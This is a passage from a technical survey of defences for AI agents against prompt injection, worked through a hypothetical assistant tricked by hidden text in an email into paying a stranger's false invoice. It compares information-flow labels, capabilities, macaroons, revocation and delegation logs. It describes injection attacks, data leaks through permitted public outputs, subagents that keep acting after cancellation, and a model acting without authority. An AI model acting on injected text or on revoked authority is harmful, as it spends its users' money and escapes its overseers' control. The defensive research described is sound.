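A more selective method tracks which data went into each call. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and copies that label to anything derived from it. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. Separate labels can protect secrets by recording who may read the data. If one document is for Ana and the finance director, and another is for Ana and the bookkeeper, only Ana may read a summary of both.

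Labels can also list everyone who could have written the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how merging text by A and B with text by C produces a label with all three names. A gate could then require everyone on the label to have permission for the call. This would apply the intersection rule to the people whose text went into the call instead of to its callers, so the stranger's permissions would finally count.

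Costa and colleagues built a system called Fides, which uses the simpler trusted and untrusted labels. If Ana's assistant used it, her request might go as follows:

1. Ana asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices. Her message gets a trusted label.
2. The assistant fetches her email. Fides labels the message bodies as untrusted, stores them in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names.
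3. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to extract the payees and amounts. The results go into new variables, also labelled untrusted.
4. The main model writes a payment call that contains variable names where the amount and account number should be. Fides fills in the values and keeps their labels.
5. Before the call runs, Fides checks the labels against the operator's policy.

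The main model never reads the white text, so the stranger can't use it to make the model do something unrelated, such as forwarding the firm's mail. The decision to make payments is trusted because it came from Ana, but the gate can now detect that the account number is untrusted.

Whether Fides stops the payment depends on the policy. An operator can require a trusted account number. Costa and colleagues suggest a similar rule for messages, which requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted body. But they say the policies in their own tests don't check tool arguments. Under such a policy the 4,800 euros would probably go out, because the stranger changed only the list of payees and Ana herself had decided to make payments.

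The stricter policy would stop the false invoice, but also all the real ones, because they arrived by email too. Siu and colleagues would let an outsider's text influence an action if the action serves the user's task, so that an agent can follow a recipe from a website. It isn't clear how this applies to payments. They treat a recipe that tells the agent which payment card to use as a violation, even though buying the ingredients serves the task. However, their combined formula would allow it. Ana's payment is ambiguous in the same way, because paying invoices is what she asked for.

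A supplier list would settle most cases. Ana could decide the rest, and this time the prompt would show her that the account number came from an email.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, also keeps untrusted data away from the model that makes the plan. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system writes plans in a restricted form of Python and checks each tool call according to where its data came from. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. Fides is more flexible because its main model may read an untrusted variable, but doing so makes the model's context untrusted, and the policy then restricts what the model can do.

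### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated workplaces. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none succeeded against Fides with its policies switched on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes against Fides, but the researchers reclassified them after examining them by hand. The cases they excluded from their counts included attacks that changed the wording of a text without changing which tools the agent used. Excluding such attacks may be reasonable for a chat message, but an altered account number in an invoice list would do real damage.

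Without any attack, the agents completed these percentages of their tasks:

| Agent using GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with policy | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The number of completed banking tasks fell by almost half, and many of the failures were by design. Several tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Others failed because GPT-4o, a model from 2024, confused the variables. With the stronger model o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so better models should recover part of the loss.

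Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on Fides, argue that this comparison is unfair to agents that use labels. Real products ask a person to approve important actions, while the ordinary agent in the benchmark carries them out without asking. They measured how many tasks each agent could finish without any approval. Using o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval before every important action finished 24.3% of tasks this way. Adding labels raised this to 35.5%, and Fides reached 50.1%. Their system, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it could take them into account when planning.

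With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as Fides (19.2 versus 36.8 across the benchmark) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%). None of the attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed that people would reject any harmful call the agent showed them.

Prudentia avoids some approvals by asking the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains ten errands, the user can declare the email trusted once instead of approving each errand. This would be risky for Ana, because she would be vouching for white text she couldn't see. To prevent this, the prompt would have to show her exactly what the model was about to read. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work.

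### Labels for plugins

Neither system covers malicious plugins. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning and assume that the tools themselves are not malicious. The labels protect against a stranger's email delivered through a trustworthy mail plugin, but not against a mail plugin written by the attacker.

An operator could label each plugin's text with its author's name. But Fides protects the main model by hiding untrusted text from it, and a skill is useless if the model can't read it. Once the model has read the skill, the model's context carries the author's name, and so does every later call. Researchers call this accumulation label creep. A session with six skills would soon attach six authors' names to every call, even a request to check the time. If the gate then required all six authors to have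 permission, it would block almost as much as Abadi and Fournet's rule.

Reading the skill in a separate subagent would partly contain the problem. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a subagent keep its tools after reading untrusted data, but the labels restrict how it can use those tools. The main agent receives the result sealed and takes on the result's label only if it opens it. Summarizing the data doesn't remove the label. In *SPA* (2026), a summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted, and one insufficiently trusted argument is enough to block a call.

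Many existing plugins have no labels. *APPA* (2026) marks their results as unknown instead of guessing whether to trust them. This is more honest than assigning a default level of trust, but somebody still has to decide what an agent may do with unknown data.

Another approach is to remove labels that don't belong. *Sightline* (November 2026) estimates which inputs actually affected a call and keeps only their labels. In tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a policy like the one in Fides blocked all 34 attack calls when it used these labels. Sightline removed more unnecessary labels than most competing methods and kept the labels for almost all of the attacker's data. Fides's guarantee, however, holds only if no label that belongs is ever dropped.

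*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists how much text each label should cover as an unsolved problem. A single message can contain text from several sources, with no reliable boundary between them. Even a perfectly labelled call would list only the authors whose text could have influenced it. Siu and colleagues regard finding the text that did influence it as an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. They note that asking the model which instruction it followed isn't enough, because it may make up an explanation afterwards.

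## Capabilities that shrink as they are passed on

Labels and intersection checks leave an agent with broad authority and are meant to catch the calls that misuse it. Under capability security, a subagent or plugin starts with no authority, and whoever launches it supplies references to the particular things it needs. A stranger's text can still mislead it, but only into misusing those references.

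Hardy's compiler would have been safe under this arrangement, because the customer knew the name BILL but had no reference to hand over.

In Ana's assistant, the mail plugin would get a reference for reading the firm's inbox, and the invoice plugin would get only the text of the messages. Approving the phone bill would give the payments subagent a reference that allows a single payment of 60 euros to the phone company, so the approval couldn't be used for anything else in the session.

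Capabilities also suit subagents that exist for only a few minutes. Miller and colleagues point out that an access-control list has to name each party that has access, which is hard when programs keep appearing and disappearing. So in practice, these lists name stable things like user accounts. In a capability system, each running copy of a program holds its own references, so a new subagent doesn't need an entry in any list.

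All this assumes a sandbox around the plugin's code, since a background program that can read the firm's payments token doesn't need a capability.

### Can anyone control a capability after handing it over?

Miller and colleagues dispute two long-standing criticisms of capabilities. The Confinement Myth, as they call it, is the claim that capabilities can't be confined because a holder can give them to anyone. The Irrevocability Myth is the claim that capabilities can't be revoked.

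Boebert made an influential argument against confinement in 1984. Suppose there are two levels of secrecy, with Alice at the lower level and Bob at the higher. Alice has a capability to write to a low-level file, and she stores a copy of that capability in the file itself. Bob is allowed to read low-level files, so he can take the capability and use it to copy secrets into a file that Alice can read.

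This attack works only if programs can send a capability anywhere they can send data. Miller and colleagues reply that nearly all capability systems keep the two separate, so permission to read a file's data doesn't let Bob extract a capability from it. Handing over a capability also requires an existing connection. Alice can give Bob access to a third program, Carol, only if she has references to both. Someone who distrusts Bob can therefore isolate him by making sure nobody with valuable references can reach him.

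To be able to revoke Bob's access to Carol, Alice can give him a reference to a small forwarding program that passes his messages on to Carol. When Alice switches the forwarder off, Bob still has his reference, but it no longer does anything for him or anyone he shared it with. Redell described this method in 1974. Miller and Shapiro explain in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier "proofs" of what capabilities could not do considered only who had access to what, and ignored what a program such as the forwarder could do with its access.

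In a 2015 mailing-list message, Peter Gutmann compared "Capability Myths Demolished" to a hypothetical "Monorail Myths Demolished" and objected that anyone can demolish any myth with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions. His objection seems unfair to the mechanisms, since operating systems such as KeyKOS and EROS implemented them. It is stronger as a point about adoption, because neither system became common.

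Miller and colleagues concede that both claims are true if capabilities work like keys that anyone can copy and give away. AI agents that use bearer tokens have this problem, because a model can write a token from its context into an email. Agent systems therefore have to keep usable tokens out of the model's text or make them useless to anyone else. Subagents and plugins are also harder to isolate, because the main agent is usually connected to all of them.

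### Macaroons

One practical form of capability is the macaroon, a token that any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced the design in *Macaroons*. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a code that nobody can compute without the key. A bank could issue and narrow a payments token like this:

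```
s0 = HMAC(bank's secret key, token number)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only payments")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "only to the phone company")
```

The token lists its restrictions in plain text and carries only the latest code. If the main agent has s1, it can add the phone company restriction, compute s2 and give the new token to a subagent. The subagent can add more restrictions, but it can't remove the main agent's because it can't work backwards from s2 to s1. The bank knows the secret key, so it can recompute the whole chain and detect any tampering.

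A macaroon is still a bearer token, so a thief can use whatever authority remains in it. Restrictions can limit the damage by tying the token to a network address or making it expire within seconds. They can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that nobody has revoked the token.

*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) applied macaroons to groups of agents. Narrowing a token was about 30 times faster than with OAuth's token exchange, which requires a request to a central server each time. This speedup hardly matters yet, because a complete request in the prototype took 10.8 seconds on average, about 10 of them spent on the language models. Services in CAPMAS still contact the central server to verify a token before they act.

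### A grant in DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, developed a more detailed system for agents. A program outside the model, called a reference monitor, keeps a table of capabilities. Agents propose actions, and the monitor decides which ones may run. Each capability has an unforgeable identifier, which the monitor links to a grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

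- **h** is the holder, the agent that may use the grant.
- **p** is the purpose, written as a path such as `invoices/pay`.
- **L** is the set of labels for the kinds of data the holder may move.
- **O** is the set of operations, such as read, transmit or delegate.
- **S** is the set of sinks, the destinations that data may go to.
- **d** is the remaining depth, which limits further delegation.
- **r** records whether someone has revoked the grant.

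The monitor allows an action under a capability only if it meets six conditions:

```
the agent proposing the action = holder
purpose of the action is within the granted purpose
operation ∈ granted operations
labels of the data ⊆ granted labels
sink ∈ granted sinks
the capability and all its ancestors are active
```

The purpose `invoices/pay` is within `invoices`, but the reverse is not true. Because the monitor checks the holder, copying a capability's identifier into an email doesn't give the recipient any authority. (This also partly answers the objection that capabilities are anonymous.)

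An agent can create a child grant for another agent, but the child must fit inside the parent:

```
purpose(child) is within purpose(parent)
labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent)
operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
sinks(child) ⊆ sinks(parent)
depth(child) < depth(parent)
```

The parent must also be active and have a depth above zero. Revoking a grant revokes every grant below it, so if a user cancels a task, a worker that later tries to continue it gets a refusal.

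DelegateGuard controls how data moves, but it can cover Ana's payments if we treat a payment order as data and each payee's account as a sink. Suppose the main agent holds the grant in the second column below and tries to create one of the two child grants for the payments subagent.

| Field | Main agent's grant | Permitted child | Refused child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Main agent | Payments subagent | Payments subagent |
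| Purpose | `invoices` | `invoices/pay` | `invoices/pay` |
| Labels | mail, invoice | invoice | invoice |
| Operations | read, transmit, delegate | transmit | transmit |
| Sinks | Ana, phone company, paper supplier | Phone company | Phone company, account ...9026 |
| Depth | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The account ending in 9026 belongs to the stranger. The main agent's grant doesn't include that account, so the monitor rejects the child grant that does, and the subagent never receives authority over it.

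The main agent might instead create the permitted subagent and mention the stranger's account only in the written task. The subagent could then propose the transfer, but the monitor would refuse it because the account isn't among the subagent's sinks. Limits in a grant are more dependable than limits in prose because they still apply if the main agent forgets to mention them. *MasDrift* (2026) warns that a subagent can receive the user's goal but lose the restrictions that came with it.

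### How DelegateGuard performed

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested five office tasks: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarising contracts, reviewing code and updating customer records. The malicious text arrived through a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The attacks were designed to send data outside the task, give a subagent extra authority, or act after a revocation. Combining these produced 45 attacked workflows, each paired with a harmless version to test whether the monitor also blocked legitimate work.

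In scripted tests, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions. This mainly shows that the program follows its rules, since every attack broke one of them. It also handled 517,401 real Enron emails correctly, but it never read their text, so that was a test of scale.

The researchers then gave the malicious text to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked all of these actions. Stronger models may propose fewer such actions, but the monitor's decision doesn't depend on which model proposes them.

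A more realistic study had 90 runs, half of them attacked. Agents running Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages over several turns and could revise their plans after a refusal. Without DelegateGuard, 38 of the 45 attacked runs leaked data (84.4%). With it, nine leaked data (20%), and all 45 harmless runs finished their tasks. In one email attack, the model retried a forbidden transfer after the monitor refused it, and the monitor refused it again.

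All nine leaks occurred in the nine attacked code review runs, so DelegateGuard stopped every leak in the other four tasks but none in code review.

In a separate test with scripted agents, DelegateGuard's capabilities and a simple list of allowed destinations both cut the leak rate from 0.73 to 0.20. DelegateGuard did better in ten other cases, blocking all of them while the list permitted them all. In five, a worker carried on after someone had cancelled its task, and in the other five, it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed destination. The researchers designed these cases to show the difference between the two methods, so the cases don't indicate how often it would matter in practice.

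### Proposition 1

Code review leaked because its legitimate output is a comment that outsiders can read, and an agent with permission to post one can put a secret in it. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this is a limit of any monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends.

Proposition 1 concerns monitors that decide using only the holder, purpose, labels, operations, sinks and chain of grants. If such a monitor authorizes a sink that outsiders can observe, there is always a way to send secret content through that sink with the monitor's approval.

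The proof compares two actions with the same holder, purpose, labels, operation and sink. One sends harmless content, which the monitor allows, and the other sends secret content. The monitor bases its decision on the same information both times, so it must allow both.

Suppose Ana's paper supplier hides an instruction in its invoice to include other suppliers' prices in the payment's reference field. The monitor would allow the payment, because the supplier is an approved payee and the prices have the same invoice label as everything else in the payment order. The monitor also can't check the amount, because DelegateGuard's grants have no field for money, so it would allow a 4,800-euro payment to the phone company too. A limit like ScopeGate's would have to catch the second payment.

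The proposition follows almost directly from the definition of such a monitor, but it usefully identifies the destinations that need another kind of protection. Of 84 attacks on three further tasks with observable destinations, 36 got past DelegateGuard. None got past it when the researchers treated all the legitimate destinations as internal.

A content monitor that blocked any output containing the secret prevented every leak, but it also stopped four of the five legitimate tasks, which needed to send the secret to the user or to an internal record. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining capabilities with content checks and explicit decisions to release particular information, but they haven't tested the combination. An operator can also prevent agents that write in public from leaking secrets by never giving them any.

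### AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, took a different approach, in which an agent requests a new signed token for each tool call. Their example banking policy issues a payment token that lasts 30 seconds and works once. Agents can pass tokens to subagents, but the rule for a child token is quite different from DelegateGuard's:

```
action(child) = action(parent)
resource(child) = resource(parent)
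call budget(child) ≤ call budget(parent)
expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)
depth(child) < depth(parent)
```

A child token can allow fewer calls and expire sooner than its parent, but it covers the same action and resource. If the main agent's token covers transfers from the firm's account, the agent can't give the payments subagent a token that only allows transfers to the phone company. DelegateGuard can narrow the destination, but its prototype has no expiry time or limit on the number of calls. A payments system would need to limit the destination, the time and the number of calls.

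AgentCap protects against a false payee mainly through a separate check. The policy marks some arguments as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment, and AgentCap refuses a recipient that appears only in untrusted content. This would stop the stranger's 4,800 euros. Like Fides, it would also block genuine invoices from new suppliers unless their account numbers appeared somewhere trusted.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of prompt-injection attacks.

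| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Loss of completed tasks when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 5.9 points |

The downside is fairly small for this much protection, though the researchers ran each condition only once. Some of the remaining attacks used arguments that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive or fields it hadn't labelled as untrusted. Others only changed the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

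These figures are better evidence about the checks on individual calls than about delegation. The evidence on delegation comes from smaller, controlled scenarios, in which AgentCap blocked all nine attempts to expand a delegated permission or reuse it in an unrelated session.

### Who writes the first grant

Every child grant depends on the top-level grant, and a capability system can't check whether that grant was sensible. In DelegateGuard, a trusted component called the adapter creates the top-level grant from a template for the task. Tran-Truong and colleagues suggest that a real product would also use the organisation's policies and the user's confirmation, particularly for a new external destination.

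In a test of adapter mistakes, adding one external address for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed. The other 15 failed only because they relied on revoked grants. Leaving out a necessary operation blocked all 45 harmless tasks. The missing operation would be obvious on the first day, but the extra address might go unnoticed until an attacker used it.

The list of payees for Ana's firm has to come from the firm's accounting system or from someone who has verified the details. If the adapter builds the list from invoices in the mailbox, the stranger's account will be in the main agent's grant and will pass every later check.

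Writing a grant by hand for every request would be impractical, so CAPMAS derives one from the user's words. A small text-matching model compares the request with descriptions of all permissions and selects the closest matches, up to a fixed number. It selects only permissions that the user already has. With more than 3,100 permissions, the model found every permission the task needed in about 91% of cases. It found none of them in 2.1% of cases, compared with 53.0% for a large language model given the same job.

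Roughly one request in eleven still lacks something it needs. Veski and colleagues consider a perfectly minimal grant impossible in general, because no fixed list of permissions can match everything people might ask for. For example, if someone asks for the average salary of a project's developers, the personnel system can't calculate it, so the agent needs permission to read individual records, which would also let it read the chief executive's salary. CAPMAS uses a language model to check whether each action fits the original request. This may help, but it brings back a check that persuasive text might fool.

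### Workers that outlive their supervisor

An agent can stop while its subagents keep running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends shutting down subagents along with their supervisor, giving them time limits in case the shutdown signal doesn't reach them, and capping how many can run at once.

Current software often falls short of this. Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*, and in all of them some cancelled work still took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. *Airlock* (2026) reports that A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, tries to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee success, and that CrewAI has time and iteration limits but no way to stop or cancel a run.

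DelegateGuard's revocation can help even if a worker keeps running, because the monitor refuses the worker's later actions. But it can't undo what the worker has already arranged. If Ana cancels the task at noon, after the payments subagent has scheduled a transfer with the bank for the next day, the subagent loses its authority but the bank still makes the transfer.

Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancelling a task, ending its process and revoking its token can all succeed while a message still waits in a queue at another company. They propose withdrawing the authority centrally and then having each outside service install a barrier against further actions that depend on it. In their simulated tests, scheduled actions still went through after a cancellation or a central withdrawal alone, but the barrier stopped them. The method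 needs the service's cooperation. If a service won't disclose what it has pending, the system has to report the result as unknown.

Revocation can also go too far. Ana and the finance director might both use the same invoice-reading subagent, and cancelling Ana's task shouldn't stop the director's. *VERA* (2026) represents delegations as a graph G and defines the agents that should lose authority when someone withdraws a delegation e:

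reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

These are the agents that had a path to a valid source of authority before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. The shared subagent still has a path through the director. Zhu and Wang add that it must not use the director's authority to finish Ana's cancelled work, so any job that continues needs a new and sufficient source of authority.

Letting agents check for themselves helps but is not enough. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents on tasks where the owner changed partway through. One GPT model completed the action without authority in 25 of 36 runs. With a tool for checking the current status, it did so in two.

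Short-lived tokens avoid much of the problem, since an abandoned worker with a 30-second token soon becomes harmless. AgentCap also revokes tokens automatically when an agent behaves suspiciously. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 by default and loses 30% of its current score for every anomaly, including refused requests. Three anomalies in a row reduce the score to 0.274, which is low enough for AgentCap to revoke all the agent's tokens. A stranger could probably stop Ana's assistant by planting text that leads to three refused requests, but that would harm her much less than losing 4,800 euros.

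### Why few products work this way

Some agent products, such as Hermes and Claude Code, already narrow a subagent's authority by limiting which tools it can use, but a subagent with a payment tool may still be able to pay anyone.

Existing outside services are one obstacle. Veski and colleagues note that these services expect a token with a single identity, so CAPMAS needs a proxy that checks the macaroon and translates each request. The proxy must hold an ordinary credential for the service, and the service's own log may be no more informative than before.

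Ordinary bearer tokens are also much easier to use. Birgisson and colleagues attribute the tokens' popularity to efficiency, wide applicability and ease of adoption, and they designed macaroons to keep those advantages. But ten years later, Madden (2024) listed reasons not to use macaroons, including that they had no standard and that few people liked the main software library. He also warned that macaroons were not "boring", meaning that adopting them would use up some of a team's limited appetite for new technology.

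For agents, the larger burden is probably deciding what each task needs. AgentCap's policies list the permitted purposes, prerequisites and sensitive arguments for every tool, and a mistake can block legitimate work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that two conflicting rules in one of their own policies made it impossible for any agent to get permission to delete customers. Their software detected the conflict before deployment, but someone still had to decide which rule was wrong.

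A firm can do this for only some of its tools. Ana's firm could put a proxy in front of the bank, require a narrow, short-lived grant for each payment, and leave its calendar and document search as they are.

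## Keeping a name attached to delegated authority

A capability works for whoever holds it, so the service that receives one doesn't need to know who is using it. This makes delegation easy, but it also makes it hard to find out later who did what. If the main agent gives the payments subagent a copy of its own capability for the bank, the bank can log each use but not which of the two agents made it.

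In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), Miller, Donnelley and Karp describe the difficulty of tracing actions to whoever is responsible as the one historical criticism of capabilities that nobody had yet refuted. Access-control lists avoid this problem because they tie each action to a user's account, so an administrator can log who acted and suspend the account. But they do little to limit damage in advance, since even a solitaire game runs with all its user's privileges. A system needs to both limit damage in advance and identify who caused it. For example, a wiki can let strangers edit its pages because they can't alter the page history, so an administrator can restore a damaged page and then suspend whoever damaged it.

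### Horton

Horton is a protocol that adds names to a capability system without changing the programs that use it. In an example, Alice, Bob and Carol are each responsible for one program, and none of them fully trusts the others. Alice can already reach both Bob and Carol, and she wants to let Bob use Carol's program.

Every connection in Horton passes through two small objects, a proxy on the caller's side and a stub on the receiver's side. Each has a label with the name of the party at the other end. Carol's stub for Alice has the label "Alice", and Carol holds Alice responsible for every request that arrives through it. To introduce Bob, the three parties do the following:

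1. Alice asks Carol, through the stub labelled "Alice", to create access for Bob.
2. Carol creates a second stub for the same program and labels it "Bob".
3. Carol wraps a reference to the new stub so that only Bob can open it, and gives the package to Alice.
4. Alice sends Bob the package along with Carol's identity.
5. Bob opens it and builds a proxy labelled "Carol".
6. Bob's program uses Carol's program through that proxy, and Carol logs the requests under Bob's name.

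Carol can now shut the stub labelled "Bob" without affecting Alice. Alice could skip these steps and give Bob her own connection, but Carol would then blame her for whatever Bob did with it.

The wrapping has to stop Alice from framing Bob or Carol. If Alice could open the package, she could send requests that Carol would blame on Bob. Sealing it so that only Bob can open it prevents this, but Alice could still seal a fake reference and tell Bob it came from Carol. Bob would then blame Carol for Alice's bad service. To prevent that, Bob replies with a box that only Carol can open, which tells her where to put the reference. If Alice made up the reference, she can't open the box, and Bob receives nothing.

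In Ana's assistant, the main agent could take Alice's part, the payments subagent Bob's and the payment tool Carol's.

| Horton | Ana's assistant |
|---|---|
| Alice reaches Carol through a stub labelled "Alice" | The payment tool logs the main agent's requests under the main agent's name |
| Alice asks Carol to create access for Bob | The main agent asks the tool for a reference for the payments subagent |
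| Carol creates a stub labelled "Bob" | The tool creates a reference labelled "payments subagent" |
| Alice passes on a package that only Bob can open | The main agent passes on a sealed reference, which the software running the subagent opens |
| Carol shuts off Bob but not Alice | The tool refuses the subagent and still accepts the main agent |

As with bearer tokens, the software around each model has to hold the keys, not the model itself.

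Horton builds new connections from existing ones, so someone has to set up the main agent's connection to the tool by other means. Miller, Donnelley and Karp add that Carol should blame Bob separately only if she has reason to believe he is independent of Alice, since "Bob" could be a name Alice made up. A subagent meets this condition poorly. It is a separate model instance, but the main agent wrote its task and the same operator runs both. Cutting off the payments subagent would achieve little if the main agent could immediately introduce another one. A plugin from an outside vendor meets the condition better.

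With Horton, the log entry for the 4,800 euros would name the payments subagent, unlike the bank's entry. It still wouldn't name the stranger, because the stranger never received a reference to anything.

### Token exchange

The closest equivalent on the web is OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as a proposed standard in 2020. A program sends a token to an authorization server and receives a different one, perhaps with narrower permissions or for another service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes delegation, where the new token identifies both the user and the agent, from impersonation, where it identifies only the user and the service can't tell the agent from the user.

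A request for a delegation token normally includes a subject token, which represents the person the work is for, and an actor token, which represents the party doing it. If the payments subagent obtained a token this way, its contents might include:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "payments",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "main-agent" }
  }
}
```

Here `sub` is the subject and `act` is the actor. The outer actor is using the token now, and the actor nested inside it came earlier. The token therefore shows the payments subagent acting for Ana after the main agent delegated to it. The IETF draft *OAuth Actor Profile* (2026) calls this sequence the delegation chain.

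The extra names would improve the bank's log. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), services often log an agent's calls the same way as the user's own, but the `act` field lets them record who authorized an action separately from who carried it out.

Under the standard, the bank must consider only the token's top-level contents and the current actor when deciding whether to allow the payment. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that prior actors "remain informational only". The bank would therefore violate the standard if it refused this token because the main agent's name is nested inside, even if it no longer trusted that agent.

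The bank therefore can't use those nested names to apply the intersection rule, which allows only what every principal in the chain may do. The authorization server would have to apply the rule earlier, by omitting from the new token any permission that a principal in the chain lacks. The bank would then enforce the token's narrower permissions without evaluating the chain.

An operator can follow the token exchange standard and still end up with tokens that name only Ana, because the actor token is optional and the authorization server decides whether to issue a token with both names. Jones and colleagues also point out that an exchange doesn't closely link the old token to the new one. Cancelling Ana's original token might leave the subagent's token working, unless the system passes cancellations on.

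### Proposals for agents

Several drafts from 2026 submitted to the IETF try to fill these gaps, but the IETF hasn't adopted them as standards.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, object that the authorization server writes the `act` chain alone, so a delegating agent leaves no evidence of its own that it agreed. The chain also lists names without the limits that applied at each step. Their draft adds a list of delegation records to the token. The authorization server signs each record, which identifies who delegated to whom, when and with what scope. If the delegating agent signs too, neither it nor the server can invent or deny the delegation alone. No step may have a wider scope than the one before.

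The authorization server can also pause a delegation to ask the user for approval, for example when an agent delegates to a new subagent. Ana would see a request from her main agent to let the payments subagent pay bills. She would reasonably agree, because the request wouldn't include the false invoice.

The draft covers only chains of delegation that run in a single line. It leaves chains that meet, such as when Ana and the finance director both delegate to the same invoice-reading subagent, to future versions. The draft expires on 8 December 2026.

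Prasad and colleagues propose six formats that differ in how much of the delegation chain the service can see. An earlier draft, IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, would have identified the particular agent when asking for the user's consent, but it has expired. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines several such extensions, including evidence of the user's consent. *HDP* (2026) cryptographically ties the original human approval to every later delegation.

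Products are well behind. *HDP* cites a 2025 index in which only one of 30 deployed agent systems signed its requests. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no production system could establish who had authorized the final action when one agent delegated to a second, which then delegated to a third.

*Delegation Without Trust*, a gap analysis from the end of August, checked four frameworks against eight requirements, including a delegation chain traceable to a person and a complete, tamper-evident log. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight by default. The Model Context Protocol met some of them, but its rules don't trace authority from one agent to another. The researchers ran an attack scenario only on LangGraph and otherwise relied on reading code or specifications.

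The researchers also compared nine existing standards and token formats against the same list. Token exchange, macaroons and the similar Biscuit token can each provide a traceable chain, but none of the nine fully provides the log. This comparison is based on the researchers' own reading of the documents, and their company sells a product in this area. Still, the finding fits how the standards work, because a token can carry names to a service without requiring anyone to record them.

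The prototype records the delegation chain in a tamper-evident log at every tool call. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, but it accepted a stolen token from an attacker who could also present the victim's identity. A name in the log is therefore only as reliable as the check that the program presenting a token is its rightful holder.

### The attribution gap

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for an action that a system properly authenticated but nobody can trace to a task a person authorized. The 4,800-euro payment is an example, since nothing in the bank's record connects it to anything Ana asked for.

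Adding a task number to the record would appear to close the gap but might make matters worse, because the payment would be listed under Ana's request to pay the invoices due this week, as though she had wanted it. An investigator also needs to know what the assistant read while working on that request.

Besanson proposes that every entry in an agent's log record the chain of principals, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the authority that applied and the rules that the system checked. Two more fields are necessary here. Without the arguments, the log would show that the subagent made a payment but not to whom. Without the sources, it would leave out the email. A full entry for Ana's case might look like this:

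| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal chain | Ana, main agent, payments subagent |
| Planner | Main agent |
| Executor | Payments subagent |
| Tool | Bank transfer |
| Arguments | 4,800 euros, account ...9026 |
| Authority used | Session approval, which Ana gave for a 60-euro phone bill |
| Rules checked | No deny or ask rule matched; the allow rule for payments matched |
| Sources read | Ana's request, the invoice plugin's list, 14 emails including one from an unknown sender |

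An investigator can start with the account number and the unknown sender. The entry doesn't establish that this email caused the payment, because the assistant also read 13 others.

Besanson also wants the log to be a tree that keeps each subagent's entries under the step that started it. Otherwise, a main agent might replace those entries with a summary such as "the agent paid the outstanding invoices". The log would still record every payment, but not the invoice plugin's part in choosing them.

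### Measuring a log

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define two measures of how well a log preserves responsibility. For each action, they write out the true chain from the party that carried it out back to the person who started the task. They count how many links an auditor can recover before the first gap.

```
attribution completeness = actions with the whole chain recovered / relevant actions
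attribution chain depth  = total number of links recovered / relevant actions
```

Suppose Ana's assistant took five relevant actions and kept a log much less complete than the entry above.

| Action | True chain | Recovered from the log | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the mail | Mail plugin, main agent, Ana | Whole chain | 3 of 3 |
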